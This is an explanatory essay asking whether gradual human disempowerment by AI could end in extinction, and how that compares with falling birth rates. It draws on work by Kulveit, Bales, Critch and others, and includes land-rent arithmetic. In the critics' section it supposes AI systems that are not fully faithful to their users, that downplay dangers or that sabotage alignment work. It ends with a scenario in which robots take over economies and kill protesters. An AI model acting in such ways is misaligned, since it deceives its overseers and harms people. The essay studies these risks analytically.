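# Could human disempowerment by AI lead to human extinction, and how does that differ from demographic decline?

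## What do disempowerment, extinction and demographic decline mean?

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which people can no longer command resources or influence the outcomes that matter to them, because AI systems have taken over the work and decisions that gave them that influence. Some researchers think this could lead to human extinction even if nobody set out to kill anyone, because people without income or political leverage might lose food, land and protection. Others expect powerless people to stay alive, and think that if AI does cause extinction, it will do so faster, through a violent takeover, an engineered disease or a war. Birth rates are also falling in much of the world, and this demographic decline could shrink the human population without AI or killing.

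The three remaining questions are whether disempowerment leads to extinction, whether other routes from AI to extinction matter more, and how falling birth rates compare with the threat from AI. The terms need defining first, because writers use "disempowerment", "doom" and "existential" for outcomes ranging from a comfortable retirement for humanity to the death of everyone.

### AI systems that act, and what they might seize

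The AI systems that matter most here take a goal, then plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. One such system, an AI "agent", placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes the same safety report, says this autonomy makes it harder for people to step in and limit the damage.

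An AI system is usually called aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the term to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their sense, an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. This broader sense is useful because an economy could stop serving people even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked. For example, every firm might replace its staff with AI, leaving nobody with wages to spend.

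In an AI takeover, AI systems take effectively all power against the will of the people who made them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes this from two other ways people could lose power. A group of humans might use AI to seize it from everyone else, or the spread of AI might make the world so complicated that people can no longer understand or steer it. Gradual disempowerment resembles that last case. People hand over one job and one decision after another, in large part because of competition, without any seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the result as a drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

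### Losing power while staying alive

Chimpanzees have almost no power and are still here. Whether they survive, and in what conditions, depends on what humans want, and chimpanzees have next to no say in what humans want. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, uses this comparison to explain the term. Humanity is permanently disempowered, in his sense, if it can never again determine its own future. Extinction then counts as one form of disempowerment, since the dead determine nothing. (He also thinks it the most likely form. That is a separate claim, and one can accept the definition and reject the forecast.)

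Dung's usage of "disempowerment" is coherent, but it already includes extinction, which makes it hard to ask whether disempowerment *leads to* extinction. That question only makes sense if disempowerment is something that happens to living people.

Kulveit and colleagues define people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and this comes in degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Wages might shrink towards zero as a share of the economy while people live on dividends or state payments, and many of them could be richer than they are today. People could lose influence over culture in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider reach than before, but whose cultures are marginal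 in the states around them.

In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, even in an economy that looks rich. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop making the things people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues also include people who live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Farmed cattle are numerous, but they have no means of ensuring their own survival.

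### Why AI's gain need not be humanity's loss

Bales points out that a simple argument for human disempowerment uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power.

Power-to is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients, who can do more with their lives. Power-over is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. When someone holds it illegitimately, someone else is disempowered. When it is held legitimately, it may disempower no one. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has plenty of power over a willing team. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources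 help with almost any goal, but this is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. For humans to lose out, something further has to happen, such as AI systems acquiring resources that people need or using their new capacities to control people.

Bales then distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they lose the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. In one of his cases, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity has no say in most of what happens, but people can still have enough to eat. Of the three losses, only incapacitation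 directly concerns the means of staying alive.

Disenfranchisement can still affect the risk of extinction, because people who care whether humanity continues make many of today's decisions. If AI systems shaped civilisation without that concern, this safeguard would be lost. Extinction would also probably end humanity's influence, though Bales adds that humans could leave behind a plan for machines to carry out.

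How far AI systems would disempower humans depends heavily on the systems' goals. A trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for controlling civilisation, but one whose goal is to make money without limit, for ever and by any means, might have a use for everything. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems have goals of the second sort and vastly exceed human abilities, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

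### Extinction, omnicide and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the end of the human species from any cause. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it. Mass starvation as a side effect of industry would therefore qualify. The paper sorts cases by whether a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or no one intended the killing.

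Omnicide and extinction can each happen without the other. An omnicide that leaves ten thousand survivors is not an extinction, and a species can die out without anyone being killed. For example, a commenter on *Levels of Doom*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, recalls a scenario in which everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. Critch and Tsimerman leave such outcomes out of their taxonomy.

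An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and people often treat the phrase as a grander name for extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why it isn't. Humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction could be the catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* could also end because its descendants evolved into another species, or because some other kind of being replaced it. From an impartial point of view, Greaves argues, neither need be a disaster, provided the successors have the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that made humans matter. (Successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors even if humans die out, is easiest to defend on that proviso. Whether machines would meet it is another matter.)

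An existential catastrophe is also possible without extinction. Greaves's examples include a totalitarian regime that controls the world permanently and a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that such a regime might arise with little or no bloodshed. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards its own ends. This is a disputable value judgement. The online post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* allows that a future outside human control could still turn out well for people, though its author thinks this would be very hard to arrange.

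The cases below are deliberately artificial. Each isolates one of the four concepts.

| Case | Disempowerment | Omnicide | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines run everything for a century while people live in comfort; people then regain control | Yes | No | No | No |
| A war kills nearly everyone; the survivors govern themselves and fully recover | No | Yes | No | No |
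| Humans slowly evolve into another flourishing species | No | No | Yes | No |
| Climate change permanently and massively cuts the number of people Earth can support | No | No | No | Yes |

### What goes wrong when the levels run together

*Levels of Doom* divides futures more coarsely, into "eutopia" (people keep the resources and the freedom to grow as they choose), disempowerment and extinction. The middle level causes confusion because some people take "disempowerment" as a euphemism for extinction, while others imagine a pleasant enough future, since plenty of people already feel powerless and basically fine.

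Arguments about AI can confuse extinction with disempowerment. Someone argues that AI will kill everyone, and someone else replies that a machine civilisation could easily spare humanity a small share of its resources. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't count against disempowerment, which many of the original arguments still support. The opposite mistake matters more for the question of extinction. People treat good evidence that humans will lose influence as evidence that humans will die.

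David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% in an August 2025 interview with Wilbin. He used "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen while the planet is still full of people, so his estimate is not a probability of extinction.

### Birth rates and replacement

Demographic decline is a lasting fall in population. Leaving migration aside, it happens when deaths outnumber births. Demographers track births with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life if, at each age, she had children at the current rate for women of that age. For whole continents, Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2026) adds up the yearly birth rates of seven age groups, from 15–19 to 45–49, and multiplies the sum by five because a woman spends five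 years in each group. If the seven rates add up to 0.42 births per woman per year, the total fertility rate is 5 × 0.42 = 2.1. Because it is based on current birth rates, the total fertility rate dips when couples postpone having children, even if they end up having just as many.

Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Where child mortality is low, it is about 2.1. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it nearer 2.20 worldwide and think global fertility has probably just dropped below it, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put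 global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and the UN's central projection is that it will fall below replacement in about two decades.

When fertility drops below replacement, a population does not shrink at once, because a large generation of young adults can keep births above deaths for decades. Low fertility also does not take power away from anyone. Italy and South Korea both have fewer than 1.4 births per woman, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), but their citizens still vote, earn wages and own property.

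### From lost influence to extinction

Gradual disempowerment would lead to extinction only through four steps. First, people lose influence over economies and states. Second, they lose the means of life, such as food, clean water and shelter. Third, no government, owner or AI system with the resources to keep them alive chooses to do so. Fourth, all of them die, including subsistence farmers and remote communities who never depended much on the world economy. Relative disempowerment covers only the first step. Absolute disempowerment can reach the second, but it need not go further, as with the cattle on the farm, which their owner keeps alive.

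The probability of extinction by this route is the probability of the first link, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the chain. For illustration, four links at 50% each give a probability of about 6%, and four at 90% each give about 66%. The probabilities have to be conditional because the links are not independent. If machines have taken the farmland, for example, probably few people are in a position to protect anyone. Kulveit and colleagues focus mostly on the first link, the loss of influence over economies, cultures and states.

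## How could people lose control of economies and states without an AI seizing power?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people largely because they need people. If AI systems could do what people do, only better and more cheaply, that need would disappear, and the researchers expect that people would lose much of their influence as a result. They published this argument for gradual disempowerment in January 2025 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

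### Why institutions serve people now

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, sue, or buy from one shop instead of another. They also have implicit influence, because states and firms run on human labour and thought. A government that starves its population runs short of taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that mistreats its engineers loses them to a competitor. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that it has restrained even dictators, who still had to keep people alive and able to work, and had to worry about rebellion.

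Duvenaud argues in an online reply to critics that the need for human staff gave people some bargaining power with bureaucracies and corporations, though it never firmly limited how badly those institutions could treat them. He argues that AI would remove this bargaining power.

According to this argument, how well institutions now serve human wants depends on both kinds of influence. As AI replaces human labour and thought, implicit influence fades, and then explicit influence weakens too. AI systems pursue whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people, and do so more effectively than human staff did. Economies, states and cultures also depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others until people are disempowered in all of them.

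The claim that explicit influence weakens too needs the most defence. Someone who loses a job keeps the vote, after all. But a vote only matters if the people in power respect the result, and one reason they do so is that ignoring it is expensive. Workers can strike, officials can refuse orders, and soldiers can stay in their barracks. A government that needed none of these people would find it cheaper to ignore them. (It might still respect the vote out of habit, law or conviction. The argument only says that one strong reason for doing so would be gone.)

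People could lose control of economies and states without any AI disobeying anyone. Imagine two freight companies with equally good AI systems. One has a manager approve every contract, which takes two hours, while the other lets its AI sign at once. If customers reward speed, the first company loses business until it drops the approval or closes. Human control of the freight industry shrinks because each step is profitable, although neither company decided that people should lose it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on governments, media and even social life, and expect those who resist it to lose out to those who don't.

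### The economy

In the United States, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, according to the figures that Kulveit and colleagues use. These shares add up to more than 100% because one divides GDP by type of income and the other by type of spending.

Suppose an economy's total output is 100, workers are paid 60 and households spend 70. At least 10 of that spending must come from sources other than pay, such as dividends, state pensions or borrowing. If AI then does nearly all the work and workers' pay falls to 5, households can keep spending 70 only if at least 65 comes from other sources. Purchases are one of the main ways people influence what firms make, and in this economy they would depend almost entirely on who owns assets and what the government chooses to pay out.

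People can also lose influence without getting poorer. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 and households still spend 70, they can buy as much as before, but their share of the economy falls from 70% to 7%. A firm deciding what to build next then has far more to gain from the other 93%, which might consist of data centres, robots and machines that make more robots. This relative disempowerment would not by itself cut people off from food, land or energy.

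Earlier machines also replaced workers, and people found other work. AI could be different because it might learn the new jobs as quickly as people do. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles lists some of the assumptions this risk depends on, including that AI systems come to do most cognitive tasks better than people, that firms automate most valuable work, and that people can't keep some high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. A commenter on that post doubts the first assumption. The commenter notes that nobody programmed computers 500 years ago, and that people with AI will be able to do things we can't imagine now. That may well be right, but new tasks preserve human bargaining power only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. The commenter also concedes that the speed of change leaves little time to adapt.

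### The state

States have needed their citizens for money, force and administration, and AI could supply all three. A state might tax the profits of AI companies, replace soldiers and police with machines, and let software process claims and draft laws. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI systems to determine which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones.

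Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies mainly on income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that revenue from AI would weaken a government's incentive to look after its people, just as oil revenue does. It recommends passing the tax early, before that incentive weakens. The tax could replace the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages, but it wouldn't make governments depend on those people again.

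The comparison with oil states is useful but limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions that predate oil wealth can survive it. Saudi citizens have little say over their government, but it spends heavily on them, which looks more like relative disempowerment than destitution. But oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, even if some of those people are foreigners. A state that needed neither its people's money nor their work would be new, so the record of oil states can't show how it would behave.

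*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts the wider argument but puts little weight on the link between taxes and representation. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and still vote. Its author thinks ordinary people have their limited influence because they could strike, rebel or stop turning up to work if pushed too far. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues say too little about physical rebellion. If he is right, automating armies and police matters more than who pays the taxes.

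### Culture, and why one system may not repair another

Culture has depended on people to produce it and live by it. A movement that told its followers to stop working or eating would soon die out, and this has kept most cultures within limits that people can survive. AI systems that write, perform and keep people company could spread ideas that are bad for people without being harmed by them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Duvenaud suggests that public opinion might even turn against spending on people if the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better.

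A healthy state could help correct a failing economy. If people lose their wages, for instance, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states could do this, but point out that it makes citizens dependent on the state. A wage earner can change employers, and can earn more if she loses her savings. Someone who lives on a state payment has no other income to turn to if the state cuts it, and by then the state may need little from her in return. The payment therefore doesn't restore the leverage she had as a worker. jesswhittles makes a similar point about a universal basic income, and suggests asking which jobs people should keep to preserve humanity's influence, including jobs in politics and infrastructure.

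Companies that profit from automation also resist attempts at repair. They can use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion, and favourable laws make them richer still. Voters might try to stop this, but they would have less money than before and live in a culture that AI systems increasingly produce.

The influence might also run the other way. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people reasonably well in many countries, so each might help keep the others in order. Prosperous voters, for example, can elect a government that protects their prosperity. People would start to lose control only if some pressure outweighed these protections. In the argument, that pressure is competition between firms and between countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined future in which governments agree to limit automation, but any country that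 cheats gains so much that the economies of those that keep the agreement shrink. Nobody has measured how strong such pressure would be compared with everyone's interest in staying in control.

### Would everyone lose power, or only almost everyone?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, offers the most detailed criticism. It accepts that human wages could disappear and that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. Without AI misalignment, it expects extreme concentration of power in a small group of people.

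His economic case is simple. People own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, then all income is income from capital, and it goes to the human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, these could fall to the bare cost of running them, because it is easy to add more computers and run more copies. And if the wages stay high, people can tax them at more than half. His political case is that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If these people have truthful AI advisers, they should be able to see their own loss of power coming, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of aligning AI solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. (He had spent a couple of days on the question, and he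 offers the number as a guess.)

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud argues that owning things has often failed to keep people in charge. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Similarly, a shareholder in a company run entirely by AI might receive dividends for decades without any real say in what the company does, and might keep them only as long as the state enforces property rights.

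The English monarchy is a weaker example of gradual decline because it lost power partly through force. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which is closer to a takeover than to a slow drift. The aristocracy is a better comparison, although it was overtaken by other people rather than by AI.

Much of this disagreement is about whether owners who hand decisions to AI would also give up the profits. Competition might well force an owner to let an AI run the business without checking in. But the AI could still hand over the profits, and the critic sees no competitive reason for it to own anything itself. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues instead that many people will set AI systems free to gather resources and pursue a goal by themselves, because systems that don't answer to an owner will do better. The freight example supports the critic here, because it shows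 why a company would stop requiring its manager's approval but not why it would stop paying its shareholders.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the same post quotes, raises a different objection. He asks when humans were ever in control, and he thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely than AI systems colluding against people across borders. The first point is partly fair, since nobody steers civilisation as a whole. But the argument depends only on human needs having shaped what institutions do, and on the possibility that they will stop doing so. The second point doesn't address the argument, which is based on competition between AI systems, not collusion. A balance of power among these systems protects people only if at least one of those holding power wants to protect them.

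The critic also built the strongest version of the argument he could, and found it more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty companies in several rival blocs develop leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt these for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they aren't completely faithful to their users. People profit from letting the systems pursue their own projects, and come to believe things that justify this. Most would rather not hear warnings, so companies sell them AI systems that play down the dangers. Those who worry use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The story is coherent, and no person ends up in charge, but it depends on AI systems staying moderately misaligned for years. The critic doubts that they would, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during that time. Either they would make progress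 and the problem would fade, or they would be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. However, some steps may be hard to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an imagined future in which, by the time people recognise the pattern, automated systems run so much of the economy that switching them off would cause immediate collapse. Duvenaud also worries that races to the bottom will stay hard to avoid even with well-aligned AI, because competition happens at so many levels at once.

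### Conflict and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as passive. Societies argue about new technology, organise around it and sometimes smash it. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters later attacked threshing machines. Writers in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation.

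Jedlička imagines two camps, one of people who live off the AI industry and one of people who have lost their work or autonomy to it. Conflict between them could slow, reverse or redirect the trend. It could also start early because people act on what they expect, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If the expectation of very powerful AI changed politics enough to redirect AI development, he would call that a social singularity. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

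Humanity as a whole is disempowered only if people lose influence everywhere. A single large society that kept its people in charge would prevent that, provided it could withstand competition from the others.

The claim about feedback is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether the state would step in to help, but they argue that these corrections would probably fail. Jedlička is right that they treat open conflict only briefly, mostly by assuming that security forces with AI could hold off a revolution.

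It is less clear whether resistance would work. By Jedlička's account, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolutions have often depended on soldiers refusing to fire. Both are cases of implicit influence, which AI would erode. People who organise while firms and armies still depend on them therefore have leverage they would lack after being replaced.

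People might not organise in time. In the scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they don't revolt because automation improves their lives at first, and most displaced workers get generous severance pay or move to gig work. Jedlička accepts that the gradual loss of control could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. Some theory also counts against his view. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a model of redistribution, regulation and repression in which automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. This gives a reason why mass unemployment might lead to a crackdown instead of concessions, though such a model isn't evidence about any actual government. Jedlička's objection makes it look unlikely that people would lose power without resisting, but it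 gives much less reason to think they would win.

### How much work AI has taken over so far

The economy that Kulveit and colleagues worry about is still some way off. Labour's share of income, the most direct measure of the economic part of their argument, is still large, at about 60% of US output. It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, for example if a few big companies gain market power, so a decline would not necessarily be due to AI.

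AI use is spreading at a moderate pace. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that 22% of US firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census question. But a firm can use AI without replacing anyone. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a sizeable gap in one group, and it is compatible with little change in the workforce as a whole.

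AI companies' self-reported figures show much faster change in their own research. Anthropic says in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

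Even if these numbers are accurate, they come from companies that build AI systems and know better than anyone how to use them, so they are a poor guide to how soon a hospital or a tax office could do the same. They matter to the argument mainly because automated research could speed up the arrival of systems that can replace people elsewhere. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

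## How could loss of control end in everyone's death?

Losing all influence over the economy and the state would kill people only if it deprived them of food, water, air or a bearable temperature. They might lose access to food and land that still exist, or the planet might change until human bodies can't cope with it. Loss of access would affect people who buy their food long before those who grow their own. A ruined climate or atmosphere would probably take longer, but it would be much harder to escape.

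### An economy with no people in it

A copper mine today depends on farms because its miners need food, as do the people who design its trucks and run the power station. A mining company that cut off the food supply would soon have nobody to dig. If machines replaced all those workers, the mine would still need trucks and electricity, but it would no longer need farms.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this separation could lead to human extinction. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he defines the machine economy as the industries needed to create and maintain machines, including mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of the industries that serve people but not machines, such as farming, health care, education and entertainment.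 He uses the term industrial dehumanization for a scenario in which the machine economy grows until it can sustain itself while the human economy withers. He expects pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three to eventually kill people in that scenario.

This requires a machine economy that can run without people. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, sketch how a few fully automated industries could form one. Mines and materials companies supply factories, which build robots and other equipment. Construction companies use the robots to build more factories and power stations, utilities supply the electricity, and freight companies transport the goods. These companies get all the customers they need from one another. Critch and Russell call this a production web. No group of industries operates this way today.

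Such an economy could survive without human shoppers because companies can sell to one another. It can keep growing as long as it builds machines faster than they wear out. Critch and Russell compare it to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect.

In Critch and Russell's story, the automated companies become increasingly hard to audit. As in the future imagined in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, people prosper at first, but by the time they recognise the danger, they depend on the automated systems. (Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.) The best ending they give is a deliberate shutdown followed by decades of deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst, people go to war with the automated companies or die before they can organise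 a defence.

Critch and Russell point out that companies in a closed loop have no commercial incentive to protect people, and then say that the companies eventually become harmful. That second step needs more support than it gets, because a company with no reason to protect people may also have no reason to hurt them. A production web that stayed the same size could leave people alone indefinitely. It becomes dangerous if it expands into land and water that people need, or if its waste reaches them, so the argument depends on growth as well as self-sufficiency. Competition makes growth likely, because a company that stops expanding risks losing out to one that doesn't, but growth isn't certain, and laws could in principle limit it.

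Critch told earlier versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the automated companies. The order doesn't change the ending, which is what "agent-agnostic" in the title means. If one company refuses to take a step, another takes it. In the third version, governments can't shut down the web of companies without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

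All the versions end with the loss of resources that people need and machines don't. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Machines could still use up or spoil these resources while doing other things. A solar company can use fertile land for its flat ground, and a chemical plant may save money by dumping waste in a clean river. The solar company has to pay for the land, so people can keep it if they can afford to pay more. But the chemical plant may not have to pay for the river, in which case being rich wouldn't protect people much.

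Critch argues that making AI systems obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because some of the people giving the orders may not care whether humanity survives. He proposes building up businesses that serve people, so that their owners have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive. He co-founded a health-care company partly for this reason. But such businesses depend on paying customers, so a hospital chain, for example, would lobby most reliably for people who still have money or a government that pays for them.

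### When people can't pay for food

Absolute disempowerment could happen even in an economy that is growing fast. AI systems could outbid people for land and energy. They might also use these resources more productively, which Kulveit and colleagues expect would add to the pressure to divert them from human uses. The goods people use would probably disappear unevenly, with some becoming expensive well before any became unavailable. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods, could become nearly free even while people lacked enough to eat.

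Someone who buys what she needs can stay alive as long as

wages + income from capital + transfers ≥ price of subsistence.

Income from capital includes dividends, interest and rent, and transfers include state pensions, benefits and charity. Subsistence means the minimum she needs to survive, including food, water and shelter. The inequality can fail even when her income is rising, if the price of subsistence rises faster.

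A government that waited for wages to fall before acting on automation might act late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Wages probably grow at first because the tasks machines can't yet do become bottlenecks, which makes people who can do them more valuable. When machines learn those tasks too, the extra pay disappears.

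Wages are only one of the three sources of income. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace says that if people lost nothing but their jobs, the upheaval would be excruciating but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. She expects people to lose more than their jobs, because AI agents capable enough to take every job, and with goals of their own, would also be better than people at investing, political strategy and persuasion. People might therefore lose all three sources of income for the same reason.

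Grace is probably right that the losses would be correlated, but some kinds of income depend less on competence than others. Workers have to be good at something to earn a wage, while shareholders, including many small children, and pensioners receive their income regardless of ability. They would lose it only if AI systems or their owners changed or ignored the laws behind it, which might happen but is an additional step beyond AI outperforming people.

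### How expensive would land have to become?

Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs 0.2 hectares of cropland to feed herself, rents that land, and has $20,000 a year from all sources. If she spends everything on rent, she can pay at most $20,000 ÷ 0.2 = $100,000 per hectare per year. If rent rises above that, she can't afford enough land to feed herself.

The average cash rent for US cropland in 2026 was $160 an acre, according to US Department of Agriculture figures in Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026). That is about $395 per hectare, so her 0.2 hectares would cost about $79 a year. Rent would have to rise about 253-fold, or about eight doublings, to reach $100,000 per hectare.

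Many people have far less than $20,000. For someone with $1,000 a year, the limit is $5,000 per hectare. That is less than thirteen times the current US rent, so rent would reach it in under four doublings. A new method that grew the same food on a tenth as much land would raise both limits tenfold, adding about 3.3 doublings to each.

| Yearly income | Land needed per person | Highest affordable rent per hectare | Doublings from $395 |
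|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.2 hectares | $5,000 | 3.7 |
| $1,000 | 0.02 hectares | $50,000 | 7.0 |
| $20,000 | 0.2 hectares | $100,000 | 8.0 |
| $20,000 | 0.02 hectares | $1,000,000 | 11.3 |

A person with twenty times another's income can afford rent that has doubled only about 4.3 more times. If rents doubled every year, the richer person would become unable to pay a little over four years after the poorer one, though the gap would be much longer if rents rose slowly.

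The calculation leaves out seeds, water, housing and everything else, so the real limits are lower. It also treats land-saving food as free, but an indoor farm under electric lamps uses a lot of electricity, which machines would be bidding for too. The cost of that electricity would offset some of the saving on land. On the other hand, the calculation holds her income fixed. A pension linked to the price of food, or a share in the companies buying up land, might rise along with the rent.

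Recent US prices show no sign of such a rise. Farm Policy News reports that average rent fell by a dollar an acre between 2025 and 2026. But the purchase price of cropland rose 21.8% between 2022 and 2026, or about 5% a year. If rent grew at that rate, it would double roughly every 14 years, and eight doublings would take more than a century. Other industries already compete for farmland on a small scale. Emmy Powell (2026) of the Texas Farm Bureau writes that energy projects and other uses add pressure to farmland markets in some areas.

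If a hectare of solar farm produces 100 kilowatts on average throughout the year, it generates 876,000 kilowatt-hours, which would sell for about $44,000 at five cents each. That is less than half of a $100,000 annual rent, even before paying for the panels. On these assumptions, a solar company couldn't outbid the person with $20,000, but it might well outbid the person with $1,000. Solar companies don't have to pay such high rents now because they can build on other land. Rents would approach these levels only if the machine economy grew so large that suitable sites became scarce everywhere, or if machines found a much more valuable use for the land than collecting sunlight.

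Rising rents also make landowners richer. Someone who owns the 0.2 hectares that feed her can ignore the rental market, and someone who owns ten hectares can feed her neighbours. An owner would lose her land only if she sold it, fell into debt, couldn't pay a tax on its new value, or had it taken from her. A government could also reserve farmland for farming whatever its market price, as planning laws in many places already try to do. High prices therefore threaten tenants and people who buy their food much more directly than they threaten owners, who are at risk mainly if the law stops protecting them.

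### A scenario in which farms disappear

Critch and Tsimerman describe a future in which all three sources of income fail without anyone intending to wipe out humanity. Companies use AI for business correspondence, and then humanoid robots become common helpers at work and at home. People befriend the robots, and many come to think of them as slaves who deserve rights. By the end of the 2020s, some legal systems give them almost the same rights as humans. In 2030, robots begin to join the workforce as legal persons, quickly outcompete people at almost everything, and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy.

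Robots take over the work, and humans lose their wages. Robots also become the majority of voters, so people lose their influence over government spending. Only the tiny fraction of people who own robots still earn income from capital, and only where the law still allows it. Landowners then find it more profitable to cover fields with solar panels and machine infrastructure than to grow food. In some regions, pollution rises to levels that are toxic to humans but harmless to machines. People protest, a few of them violently, and machines kill the violent ones "as pests". Farming ends worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects.

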